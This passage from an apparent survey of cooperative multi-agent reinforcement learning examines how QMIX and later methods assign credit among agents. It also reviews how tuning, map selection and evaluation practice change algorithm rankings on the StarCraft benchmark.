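*Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021) reports that the derivatives of QMIX's team value with respect to the utilities kept growing during training on a predator-prey task. Because their scale can drift in this way, a larger derivative late in training does not by itself show that an agent has become more important.

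### How equal the gradients are

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting QMIX*, measured how evenly trained mixers spread the derivatives across agents. They divide each derivative by the sum over all agents, which gives shares $p_a$, and compute the normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} p_a \log p_a, \qquad p_a = \frac{\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_a}{\sum_{b}\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_b}$$

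$H$ is 1 if all shares are equal and 0 if one agent's share is 1. In the original mixer above, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an $H$ of 0.47, while the rescaled version gives 1. $H$ therefore depends on the arbitrary scale of each agent's utilities.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the entropy throughout training on eight SMAC maps and two grid-based tasks, with five runs each. Median entropy was between 0.972 and 0.997, so they conclude that QMIX gives agents almost equal credit.

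Entropy is not very sensitive to small differences between shares, so these numbers can make the shares look more equal than they are. For small differences, $1-H$ is approximately $v^2/(2\ln n)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the median entropy into a typical spread.

| Map | Agents | Median entropy | 5th percentile | Approximate spread of shares |
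|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 15% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 17% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 18% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 0.988 | 0.961 | 24% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 0.972 | 0.870 | 25% |
| 3s5z | 8 | 0.984 | 0.941 | 26% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 0.977 | 0.924 | 27% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 0.983 | 0.917 | 33% |

On 3s_vs_5z, shares of 45%, 30% and 25% would give about the median normalized entropy, though one Stalker's error would be 1.8 times as large as another's. On 27m_vs_30m, a mixer that gave one Marine no weight and the other 26 equal weights would still have a normalized entropy of 0.989. For the grid-based tasks, the recorded values are averages over training batches, which can hide larger differences in individual states. The same may be true of the StarCraft values.

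Near-equal shares may also be correct when the units are interchangeable. The spreads are smallest on the three maps where every ally is a Marine, as one would expect if the mixer reflected real differences between units. But two Marines are interchangeable only in equivalent situations. A Marine about to kill an enemy contributes more at that step than one that is out of range.

Dead units are a clearer case because they can only take a "no-operation" action, so they have no choice that could affect the reward. If four of the eight units on 3s5z were dead and had no weight, the entropy could be at most 0.67. The fifth percentile of the entropy was 0.941, which suggests that dead units usually keep a substantial weight. This does little direct harm because a dead unit has no actions to rank, but it is evidence against reading the derivative as a contribution.

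The agents' networks can also reflect differences in contribution that the mixing weights don't. A Marine can see whether an enemy is in range, so its network can output a large utility gap when its choice matters and a small one when it doesn't. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor the later study of agent identity described below reports weights multiplied by utility gaps, so their measurements can't show whether QMIX's credit is as equal across agents as its gradients are.

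### Forcing the weights to be equal

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether differences between the agents' weights are useful. Their variant, QMIX-simple, adds up the utilities before mixing them:

$$Q_{tot} = w_2(s)\,\mathrm{ELU}\Big(w_1(s)\sum_a Q_a + b_1(s)\Big) + b_2(s)$$

All four state-dependent terms are single numbers, and the two weights are non-negative. Every agent has the same derivative, $w_2(s)\,\mathrm{ELU}'(\cdot)\,w_1(s)$, which can still change with the state.

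QMIX-simple performed about as well as QMIX on most of the ten tasks. It was slightly worse on 3s5z and better on MMM2, where different weights might seem most useful because the team has a healer and two kinds of soldier. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small drops to the smaller hypernetworks. The paper gives these results only as learning curves. The StarCraft runs lasted 2 million steps, and longer runs might show differences that these missed.

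In the earlier ablations, QMIX-Lin beat VDN-S on 3s5z, which suggested that weights that vary with the state are useful. The QMIX-simple result suggests that much of this benefit may come from scaling all agents' utilities by a shared weight. A shared weight is enough to fit the earlier example with the real enemy and the decoy, because only one agent's action ever matters there, and how much it matters depends on the state.

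### Training the weights to differ

Zhao and colleagues take the equal gradients as a defect and add the entropy to the loss, so that training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\big(y_i - Q_{tot}\big)^2 + \lambda H\Big]$$

The second term updates only the mixing network and rewards unequal derivatives, regardless of which agent has the larger one. The regulariser can therefore lower $H$ without changing the agents' contributions. In the gunner and scout example, training could lower $H$ from 1 to 0.47 by moving from the rescaled version to the original one, while each agent's effect on the team value stayed the same.

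In the paper's learning curves, the method learned faster than QMIX early in training and finished higher on MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m. It performed about as well as QMIX on the two grid-based tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from three values by grid search but ran QMIX with its default settings. The gain also fits poorly with their finding that QMIX-simple, whose entropy is always 1, did better than QMIX on MMM2.

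In a second study, *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested whether QMIX uses the agents' identities at all. They shuffled the order of the utilities before each round of training, so the mixing network couldn't learn which input belonged to which agent. QMIX performed about as well with shuffling as without it on 2c_vs_64zg and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The result on the second map is weak evidence because QMIX's results without shuffling varied widely between runs there.

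Their remedy, contrastive identity-aware learning (CIA), collects an agent's derivatives over a whole battle into a list $\mathbf{x}^k$. It also learns an identity vector $\mathbf{w}^k$ of the same length for each agent, and adds to the TD loss $\alpha$ times

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}^k\cdot\mathbf{w}^k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathbf{x}^{j}\cdot\mathbf{w}^k)}$$

This term is small if agent $k$'s identity vector matches its own derivatives better than those of its teammates. Training therefore encourages each agent to have a recognisable pattern of derivatives over time. With two agents, a permanently larger weight for one would be enough to tell them apart. The loss contains no information about which agent helped, so a recognisable pattern could still misrepresent the agents' contributions.

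Liu and colleagues compared CIA with QMIX and reran the entropy regulariser. The table shows average win rates over the last 500,000 training steps, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with entropy regulariser | QMIX with CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 89% ± 11 | 91% ± 4 | 95% ± 1 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 91% ± 7 | 85% ± 18 | 95% ± 2 |
| 7sz | 33% ± 5 | 28% ± 6 | 29% ± 10 |
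| 6h_vs_8z | 36% ± 36 | 12% ± 28 | 49% ± 16 |
| corridor | 58% ± 40 | 56% ± 40 | 80% ± 17 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 38% ± 34 | 9% ± 11 | 87% ± 4 |

The entropy regulariser did worse than QMIX on five of the six maps. The exception, 10m_vs_11m, is also the only one of the six that Zhao and colleagues used. CIA beat QMIX on five maps, but only its 49-point gain on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Adding CIA to QPLEX also raised the win rate on five maps, including a rise from 13% to 63% on 6h_vs_8z, but lowered it from 38% to 27% on corridor.

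Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from eight values separately for each map, which gave CIA an advantage over QMIX. They present CIA mainly as a way to make agents behave differently from each other. More varied behaviour could improve exploration and so raise the win rate, even if the credit were no more accurate.

They also built a small game called Turn, in which the right pattern of credit is partly known. Two agents take turns eating apples of their own colour on a 5-by-5 grid. The team earns 10 for each apple. The agent waiting for its turn is trapped, and the team loses 1 if that agent tries to move. In a sample episode, CIA's derivatives rose for each agent in turn, whereas QMIX sometimes gave the trapped agent the larger derivative.

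The comparison between agents is ambiguous because their utilities may have different scales. The alternating rise in the derivatives is more informative because it compares each agent with itself. But an agent that can tell it is trapped could change its own utility gap instead, so credit can be correct even if the derivatives don't alternate.

### Methods that compute credit explicitly

Zhao and Xie's multi-level method, MACA, defines credit first and trains the agents on it, rather than reading credit from a mixer. Like COMA, it subtracts a baseline from the predicted value of the joint action, but its baseline is a weighted average of three, with weights that depend on the state. The first replaces only the agent's own action with its average behaviour, the second replaces every agent's action in this way, and the third replaces the actions of the agent and the teammates that an attention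 network selects as most closely related to it.

Zhao and Xie compared MACA with PPO-Mix, which has a QMIX-style mixer in its critic, and with PPO-Sum, which uses a plain sum as VDN does. All three methods used the MAPPO training framework, with five runs per task. On six SMACv2 tasks, MACA's win rate was 17 to 43 percentage points higher than PPO-Mix's. With ten Protoss units on each side, for example, MACA won 75.8% of battles, while PPO-Mix won 33.0% and PPO-Sum won 26.0%.

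Some of this lead may come from MACA's transformer critic. The win rate was 55.8% with that critic and only the baseline that replaces every agent's action, which gives all agents the same signal. The remaining 20 points are better evidence for the credit calculation, although results without it varied widely between runs. The win rate was 0.3% with only the baseline that replaces the agent's own action. This version defines individual credit most clearly, so a clear definition evidently doesn't guarantee good learning.

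Ji and colleagues base their method, CORA, on the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. For each group of agents $C$, it estimates the advantage $A_C$, which is how much better than usual the team would do if the group took its sampled actions and everyone else behaved as usual. It then looks for individual credits that satisfy

$$\sum_{i} A_i = A_{\text{team}}, \qquad \sum_{i\in C} A_i \ge A_C - \epsilon \;\text{ for every group } C$$

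with $\epsilon$ as small as possible and a penalty for very uneven credits. In the earlier game where agent 2's experiment turns agent 1's gain of 5 into a loss of 5, the smallest possible $\epsilon$ is 2.5, which gives agent 1 a credit of 2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5. CORA can therefore encourage one agent and discourage the other in the same step, which QMIX's non-negative derivatives can't do.

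In the StarCraft experiments, CORA learned faster and won more often than MAPPO and HAPPO, a related method that updates the agents one after another. Ji and colleagues used five SMAC maps, none of them rated "super hard", with eight runs each. They didn't compare CORA with QMIX or another factorised method, so the experiments don't show an advantage over learned mixing weights.

Le and Ta start with separate rewards for each agent and use a graph of who can influence whom. An agent learns from a teammate's rewards only from the time its own action could have affected that teammate. They tested this on level-based foraging, where agents collect food together and each receives a reward according to its part. On a normalised scale, independent policy-gradient agents scored 0.89 with a learned graph, 0.66 with only their own rewards and 0.68 with the team's total reward. QMIX, trained on the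 total, struggled in two of the three original scenarios.

This comparison partly reflects a difference in information, because the graph method receives individual rewards that QMIX does not. On SMAClite, Le and Ta credited each unit with the damage it caused, but the learned graphs brought no improvement and QMIX did consistently well. Damage is also a poor measure of contribution, as the kiting Stalkers showed. Le and Ta point out that a bonus for kills can encourage units to steal kills from teammates.

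*HySTAR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a softmax to calculate a share $w_i$ for each agent, then multiplies the team's advantage by $N w_i$, where $N$ is the number of agents. The shares add up to 1, so the agents' average signal equals the team's advantage. With two agents, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 turn a team advantage of 4 into signals of 7.2 and 0.8. As in QMIX, no agent's signal can have the opposite sign from the team's.

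HySTAR had the best or joint-best win rate on 11 of 12 SMAC maps. It won 98.3% of battles on 6h_vs_8z and 100% on 27m_vs_30m, compared with 9.4% and 39.1% for QMIX. But HySTAR's agents share information when they act, while QMIX's don't, so these gaps can't be attributed to credit assignment. The paper's main ablations change how the critic groups agents and don't test the method with equal shares.

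### Checking credit against a known answer

The main experiments for these four methods don't compare the calculated credits with known contributions. Le and Ta come closest. On foraging, their learned graphs worked almost as well as a hand-built graph that linked nearby agents. But this comparison tests which agents can affect which others, not how much each one contributes, and the hand-built graph was itself a rule of thumb.

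A proper check would first require a definition of contribution, because a method could look accurate under one definition and wrong under another. For example, the difference reward and the Shapley value disagree when either of two gunners could have destroyed the enemy alone.

It would also need a simulator that can return to a saved state, change one agent's action, and continue with the same random events. For eight agents with ten available actions each, trying every alternative takes 72 replays per step. Each replay has to keep the trained agents' behaviour fixed and run to the end of the battle, since a retreat may help only much later. Moghaddasi's wildfire benchmark already allows such replays, and an open-source simulator such as SMAClite could probably be adapted for them.

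One could then compare the replayed change in return with the change that QMIX's team value predicts for the same switch of action. The predicted change doesn't depend on how the utilities are scaled. VDN-S and QMIX-simple should go through the same test. If their predictions were as accurate as QMIX's, separate weights for each agent would not be improving credit assignment, whatever values those weights took.

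## Algorithm comparisons on the original StarCraft benchmark

Researchers have rarely checked the credit assigned to agents against a known answer, so the evidence for QMIX has come mainly from its win rates in SMAC. QMIX led the early comparisons by a wide margin. Most of that lead later disappeared when researchers changed the training settings, and methods that do not try to divide credit among agents reached similar scores.

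### The first results

In 2020, Rashid and colleagues compared QMIX with VDN, independent Q-learning and COMA on all 14 SMAC maps. The table gives the final win rates, in percent, from the paper's appendix and orders the maps by QMIX's lead over VDN. The last column gives the win rates of the script that attacks the nearest enemy.

| Map | QMIX | VDN | QMIX's lead over VDN | Independent Q-learning | COMA | Script |
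|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 69 | 1 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 21 | 37 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s5z | 97 | 84 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | 97 | 91 | 6 | 21 | 31 | 81 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 99 | 97 | 2 | 75 | 43 | 90 |
| corridor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97 | 97 | 0 | 34 | 7 | 12 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
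| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 70 | 0 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 87 | 91 | −4 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 85 | 94 | −9 | 99 | 64 | 43 |

These scores average 65% for QMIX, 53% for VDN, 31% for independent Q-learning and 18% for COMA, which is slightly below the script's 19%. At its best point during training, QMIX led every other method on eight maps. No method won more than 3% of battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z or corridor.

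QMIX's lead over VDN comes almost entirely from MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg. These three maps account for 154 of the 166 points by which QMIX's summed score exceeds VDN's. On the other 11 maps, QMIX averages 67% and VDN 66%.

Independent Q-learning did best on bane_vs_bane, where it easily found a winning strategy while the other methods struggled and varied widely between runs. Each agent's share of the reward should be especially hard to detect in this scenario because the team has 24 agents. Evidently, a large team can sometimes learn to win without a method that divides credit.

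Rashid and colleagues also tried QTRAN on three maps. It did not perform well on 3s5z and took far longer than VDN and QMIX to learn 2s3z, so they didn't test it on the other maps.

### Retuning QMIX

By 2021, researchers had reported higher scores for several successors to QMIX and usually attributed the gains to a more expressive mixer. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) found that the implementations behind these results also differed in their training settings. The published rankings also conflicted, with QPLEX beating QMIX in one paper and losing to it in another.

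Hu and colleagues varied QMIX's settings one at a time, with eight copies of the game running in parallel.

| Setting | Comparison | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam instead of RMSProp | Win rate up 100 points on corridor |
| Learning target | Many steps ahead instead of one | Faster learning, but harmful if distant steps count too much |
| Replay memory | 5,000 episodes instead of 20,000 | More stable learning |
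| Network width | 256 units instead of 64 | Up 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
| Period over which random actions decrease | 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 | Up 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z |

Both optimisers scale each weight's update based on its recent gradients. Adam also averages the direction of recent updates, which speeds up learning when new data arrive quickly.

The new learning target uses eligibility traces, a standard way to pass rewards back over several steps at once. In QMIX's usual target, a reward that arrives ten steps after a move needs many rounds of updates to affect the value of that move. The version that Hu and colleagues used, Peng's Q(λ), averages targets of every length:

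$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}\,G_t^{(n)}, \qquad G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n \max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{tot}(t+n,\mathbf{u})$$

The $n$-step target $G_t^{(n)}$ sums $n$ actual rewards and uses the predicted team value for the rest. With λ = 0.6, the one-step target has a weight of 0.4, the two-step target 0.24 and the three-step target 0.144. Longer targets depend less on the predictions, which are inaccurate early in training, but contain more noise. They also reflect the actions the agents took when the data was collected, which is one reason to keep the replay memory short.

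Hu and colleagues then tuned QMIX separately for each map. Its best median win rate rose from 0% to 100% on corridor, from 3% to 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z and from 56% to 100% on 27m_vs_30m. Their starting version already won 98% of battles on MMM2 and all of them on 2c_vs_64zg, compared with 69% and 58% in the 2020 paper. It trained on batches of 128 episodes instead of 32, and these experiments used about 10 million time steps. They also used a newer release of StarCraft II, so the scores from the two papers aren't strictly comparable.

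None of these changes affects how QMIX uses the global state. Eligibility traces help assign credit across time steps, and a longer period of random actions helps the agents discover good tactics. Even the gain from wider networks came more from widening the agents' recurrent layers than from widening the mixer.

### The same settings for VDN and QMIX's successors

Hu and colleagues next compared QMIX with competing methods. They looked for one set of settings per method instead of tuning for each map. The table shows the median win rates of the five methods based on Q-learning.

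| Map | QMIX | VDN | Qatten | QPLEX | Weighted QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 75 | 43 | 62 | 68 | 56 |
| corridor | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84 | 87 | 82 | 78 | 75 |
| MMM2 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
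| 27m_vs_30m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average of the nine maps** | **94.3** | **90.4** | **92.7** | **91.9** | **89.8** |

The paper reports averages of 94.9% for QMIX and 91.2% for VDN, but these include a predator-prey task. On the nine StarCraft maps alone, QMIX leads by an average of 3.9 points, almost entirely because of 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where it leads by 32 points. On the other eight maps, QMIX averages 96.8% and VDN 96.4%.

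QMIX's lead over VDN in 2020 came from three maps on which the two methods now perform almost equally. VDN's win rate rose from 21% to 100% on 2c_vs_64zg, from 0% to 100% on 27m_vs_30m and from 1% to 96% on MMM2. The gap between VDN and QMIX, summed over these maps, fell from 154 percentage points to 4.

VDN ignores the state, yet on eight of the nine maps its agents ended up winning about as often as QMIX's. This result is the most direct challenge to the idea that SMAC requires state-conditioned mixing. The state may have added little there because SMAC battles have almost no randomness. It could still have saved training time, since scores near 100% don't show how quickly the methods learned.

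The gap on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is hard to interpret because QMIX differs from VDN in its use of the state, its nonlinear function and its extra layer, any of which could have helped. The settings may also have favoured QMIX. Hu and colleagues searched for general settings on 5m_vs_6m and on 3s5z_vs_3s6z itself. They then gave VDN and Weighted QMIX the same settings as QMIX, because they found that the best settings for methods of this kind were similar.

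Chance could also account for some of the gap, since each score is a median of five runs and the table gives no measure of spread. In their study of agent identity, Liu and colleagues found that QMIX's win rate on this map had a standard deviation of 34 points between runs. If both methods varied that much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 22 points, and a gap of 32 would be weak evidence. Another study, described below, measured a standard deviation of only 5 points for QMIX, which would make the gap convincing.

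The more expressive mixers had no overall advantage over QMIX. Qatten did about as well as QMIX except on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. QPLEX scored lower than QMIX on four maps, Weighted QMIX scored lower on five, and neither scored higher on any. Hu and colleagues cut QPLEX's mixer from 476,000 parameters to 152,000 to bring the networks closer in size, so QPLEX might have done better with its original mixer.

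### Does the monotonicity constraint help?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the constraint is an advantage in tasks like SMAC. They point out that performance falls from QMIX to QPLEX, Weighted QMIX and LICA, which has no constraint and averaged 29%. VDN doesn't fit this pattern, since it has the strongest constraint by their ranking but scored below QMIX, Qatten and QPLEX.

LICA is also a poor test of the constraint, because it trains policies directly and differs from QMIX in many other ways. Hu and colleagues also reduced its critic from about 30 million parameters to 389,000 and trained LICA on 10 million time steps, whereas its inventors had used 64 million.

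Two other experiments isolate the constraint better. Hu and colleagues tested it in VMIX and RIIT, which are policy-gradient methods with a monotonic mixer in the critic. These methods don't need the constraint for consistency, because their agents don't choose actions by maximising the critic's utilities. Yet both learned less efficiently when Hu and colleagues removed only the absolute value that keeps the mixing weights non-negative. *Beyond Monotonicity* likewise found that QMIX did very poorly without the constraint unless its targets and exploration also changed. The constraint therefore seems to help under common training methods, even though it restricts what the mixer can represent.

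Hu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. They call a task purely cooperative if, in every state, raising the utilities of some group of agents raises the team value and raising one agent's utility never lowers another's. They claim that a monotonic mixer can represent any such task, and that SMAC can be seen as one because its reward can be divided fairly. In that division, each unit gets the points for its own damage, units near a kill share the bonus for it, and all units share the bonus for winning.

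The proof relies on the claim that if raising one agent's utility lowers the team value, some other agent's utility must have fallen. This is a gap, because the derivative in question holds all the other utilities fixed. No monotonic mixer can represent the earlier game with rewards of 2, 1 and 8, even though the game appears to meet both conditions, since raising both utilities together raises the team value from 2 to 8 and neither utility lowers the other.

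Dividing the reward fairly doesn't divide its future value into independent parts either. In 3s_vs_5z, the damage one Stalker will deal depends on whether another keeps the Zealots busy. The team's value is still a sum of each unit's expected damage, kills and share of the win, but every term depends on what the whole team does. VDN needs each term to depend only on one agent's action and history.

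Hu and colleagues also argue that the constraint speeds up learning by halving the range of each mixing weight, so that with $N$ weights only $(1/2)^N$ of the settings remain. Many of the excluded settings are redundant, though, because reversing the sign of an agent's utilities and of all its mixing weights leaves the team value unchanged. A smaller search space also isn't always better, as VDN's lower score on 3s5z_vs_3s6z shows.

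For tasks that a monotonic mixer can't represent, Hu and colleagues suggest changing the reward. In the three-action game where the reward is 12 if both agents choose A and -12 if only one does, they reduced the penalty to 0.5, and QMIX then found the best joint action. With the smaller penalty, A is an agent's better choice if its teammate chooses A more than 1/26 of the time, rather than more than 1/3. This works if the penalty is only a training signal, but if it stands for a real loss, such as a destroyed robot, the agents will learn to take risks they should avoid.

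### Independent agents with limited updates

Policy-gradient methods posed a more basic challenge to learned mixing. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained independent agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used single-agent algorithm. In their method, IPPO, each agent learns from the full team reward, without any division of credit. Each agent's critic predicts future reward from that agent's own recent observations, so training does not use the global state. The agents do share network parameters.

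PPO limits how much an agent's behaviour can change in response to one batch of experience. It maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u^a \mid z^a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u^a \mid z^a)}$$

where $z^a$ is the agent's observation and $A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected things went after the action. The clip function keeps the ratio $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose an agent chose an action with probability 0.5 and things went well. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rising once the new probability passes 0.6, so there is nothing to gain by increasing it further.

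After 10 million time steps, IPPO's median win rate was 80% on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. It clearly outperformed QMIX on all three maps. The comparison came before Hu and colleagues showed how much tuning could improve QMIX on these maps, and IPPO's settings differed between maps.

Without clipping, the independent agents did poorly on all six maps in the ablation, and lowering the learning rate didn't fix this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping helps because it prevents sudden, damaging changes in behaviour. Limiting everyone's updates also makes each agent's teammates more predictable. Clipping limits the damage from a misleading signal, but an agent still can't tell which part of the reward it caused.

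They also argue that SMAC lacks the coordination problem of the three-action game, possibly because agents can coordinate in a series of easier steps. IPPO failed in a stag hunt, a game that penalizes an agent for trying to cooperate alone. Its success on SMAC therefore doesn't mean that independent learning is enough for tasks that penalize failed coordination.

When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues replaced IPPO's local critics with a critic that received the global state, win rates fell substantially on several hard maps. They therefore asked what makes the state useful in QMIX.

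### MAPPO and the form of the state

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) explains part of that puzzle. It compares MAPPO, whose critic receives the global state, with IPPO and QMIX on 23 SMAC maps, using six runs per method and up to 10 million time steps. The table gives results for six of the harder maps, alongside two sets of QMIX results from Hu and colleagues.

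| Map | MAPPO (Yu) | IPPO (Yu) | QMIX (Yu) | QMIX before tuning (Hu) | QMIX, general settings (Hu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 | 84 | 90 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 98 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 3 | 75 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 | 56 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 | 0 | 84 |
| corridor | 100 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 0 | 100 |

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on every map in the table. But QMIX's scores in the last column, which come from a second study, average 91.5%, against 91.0% for MAPPO. The two studies used different code and may have scored runs differently, so this small difference doesn't show that QMIX is better. The last column does show that MAPPO's large leads on 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m depended on how well QMIX was set up.

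Yu and colleagues gave QMIX and MAPPO equally large searches for good settings. They left eligibility traces out of QMIX's search and always had the chance of a random action reach its minimum after 50,000 steps. Hu and colleagues later found that both settings matter on the map 6h_vs_8z. An equally large search is fair only if it covers the settings that matter for each method.

Comparing the QMIX columns also helps separate the effects of tuning. Yu and colleagues trained QMIX with Adam, without traces or longer exploration, and it won 84% of games on corridor and 83% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Hu and colleagues' untuned version used RMSProp and won almost no games on either map. Using Adam was not enough for a high win rate on 6h_vs_8z, where exploration is hard.

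Results for QMIX's successors varied just as much between studies. Yu and colleagues reported QPLEX win rates of 0% on corridor and 1.5% on 6h_vs_8z, while Hu and colleagues reported 96% and 78%. For Weighted QMIX, the win rate on both corridor and MMM2 was 0% in the first study and 96% in the second, though the two studies used different weighting schemes.

Access to the state made little difference to PPO. MAPPO and IPPO finished within 4 points of each other on 22 of the 23 maps, and MAPPO led by 24 points on the other, 27m_vs_30m. With 27 agents, one unit's observations may reveal too little about the battle for its critic to predict the team's reward well.

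The critic's input mattered more. SMAC's global state omits some of the information available to each agent, including which actions it can take. Critics that received only this state did worse on the harder maps than critics that also received the agent's own observation. Concatenating all the agents' observations worked badly, especially in large teams, because it made the input so long. MAPPO's scores in the table come from a critic that received the global state and the agent's observation, with repeated features removed.

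Yu and colleagues similarly added all the agents' observations to the state input of QMIX's mixer. The win rate rose from 9.4% to 39.8% on 6h_vs_8z but fell slightly on corridor, from 84.4% to 81.2%. The gain on 6h_vs_8z is some of the better evidence that information in the mixer can matter on SMAC, since the agents' own inputs stayed the same. It also qualifies Liao and colleagues' finding that adding observations can hurt. In their test, the extra observations repeated what the mixer already received, whereas SMAC's state lacks some of what the observations contain.

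Parameter sharing had a much larger effect than the state. When Yu and colleagues gave each MAPPO agent its own networks instead of shared ones, the win rate fell from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2 and from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z. Agents that share networks learn from each other's experience, so the drop is little evidence about credit assignment. A comparison between two credit assignment methods could not show which assigns credit better if only one of them shared parameters.

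### How evaluation choices change the ranking

The ranking also depends on which maps researchers choose. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the original SMAC runs. With all 14 maps, QMIX was clearly better than VDN. When they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, which is a typical selection in published work, QMIX's advantage disappeared and VDN learned faster.

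The six maps they selected include none of the three that account for most of QMIX's lead. In the final scores from 2020, QMIX averages 58% on these six maps and VDN 59%. Authors who choose maps after seeing their results could therefore report either ranking from the same runs.

Training length can also reverse a ranking. When Yu and colleagues stopped training earlier, to match a previous study, QMIX won 83% of battles on MMM2 and MAPPO won 52%. With up to 10 million steps, MAPPO won 91% and QMIX won 88%. QMIX reuses old episodes from its replay memory, whereas MAPPO discards its data after a few updates, so QMIX tends to learn more from a small amount of play.

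Whether it is fair to give every algorithm the same amount of play depends on the purpose of the comparison. In a fast simulator, computing time may matter more than the number of battles. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) therefore gave methods such as PPO ten times as many steps as methods that reuse data (40 million and 4 million on SMAC). They tuned all nine algorithms separately, but only on 3s5z, and used the chosen settings on their other SMAC maps. Settings that suit an easy map may not suit one where exploration is hard.

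Papers report very different scores even for the same algorithm on the same map. Gorsane and colleagues collected QMIX's results from 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found large discrepancies on several maps. On MMM2, the game version and training length explained some of the spread, but scores still differed among papers whose reported details all matched. About a third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty.

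These discrepancies matter because comparing a new method with a weak version of QMIX can make the new method look better. In the 2026 comparison with HySTAR, the QMIX scores on 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m are identical to those of Yu and colleagues. The comparison probably reused these older results, although Hu and colleagues had since reached far higher scores with general settings.

To make comparisons more reliable, Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per method, a fixed set of maps and the same computing budget for tuning each baseline. They would still test agents on 32 battles at regular intervals, but then test the best policy on 320 new battles. If that policy's true win rate is 50%, the larger test reduces the standard error from about 9 percentage points to 3. Using new battles also removes most of the upward bias that comes from reporting the best of many test results.

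For the overall score, they recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. One failed run then has little effect, and the score still uses more of the data than a median does. To estimate the score's uncertainty, researchers repeatedly draw new samples from the runs on each map and recompute it.

Evaluation practice was slow to change. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that QMIX's reported scores still varied widely on all but the easy maps. The share of papers reporting their number of test battles fell from 75% in 2021 to 63%. Few papers included independent learners as a baseline, despite IPPO's results, and only 16% included MAPPO.

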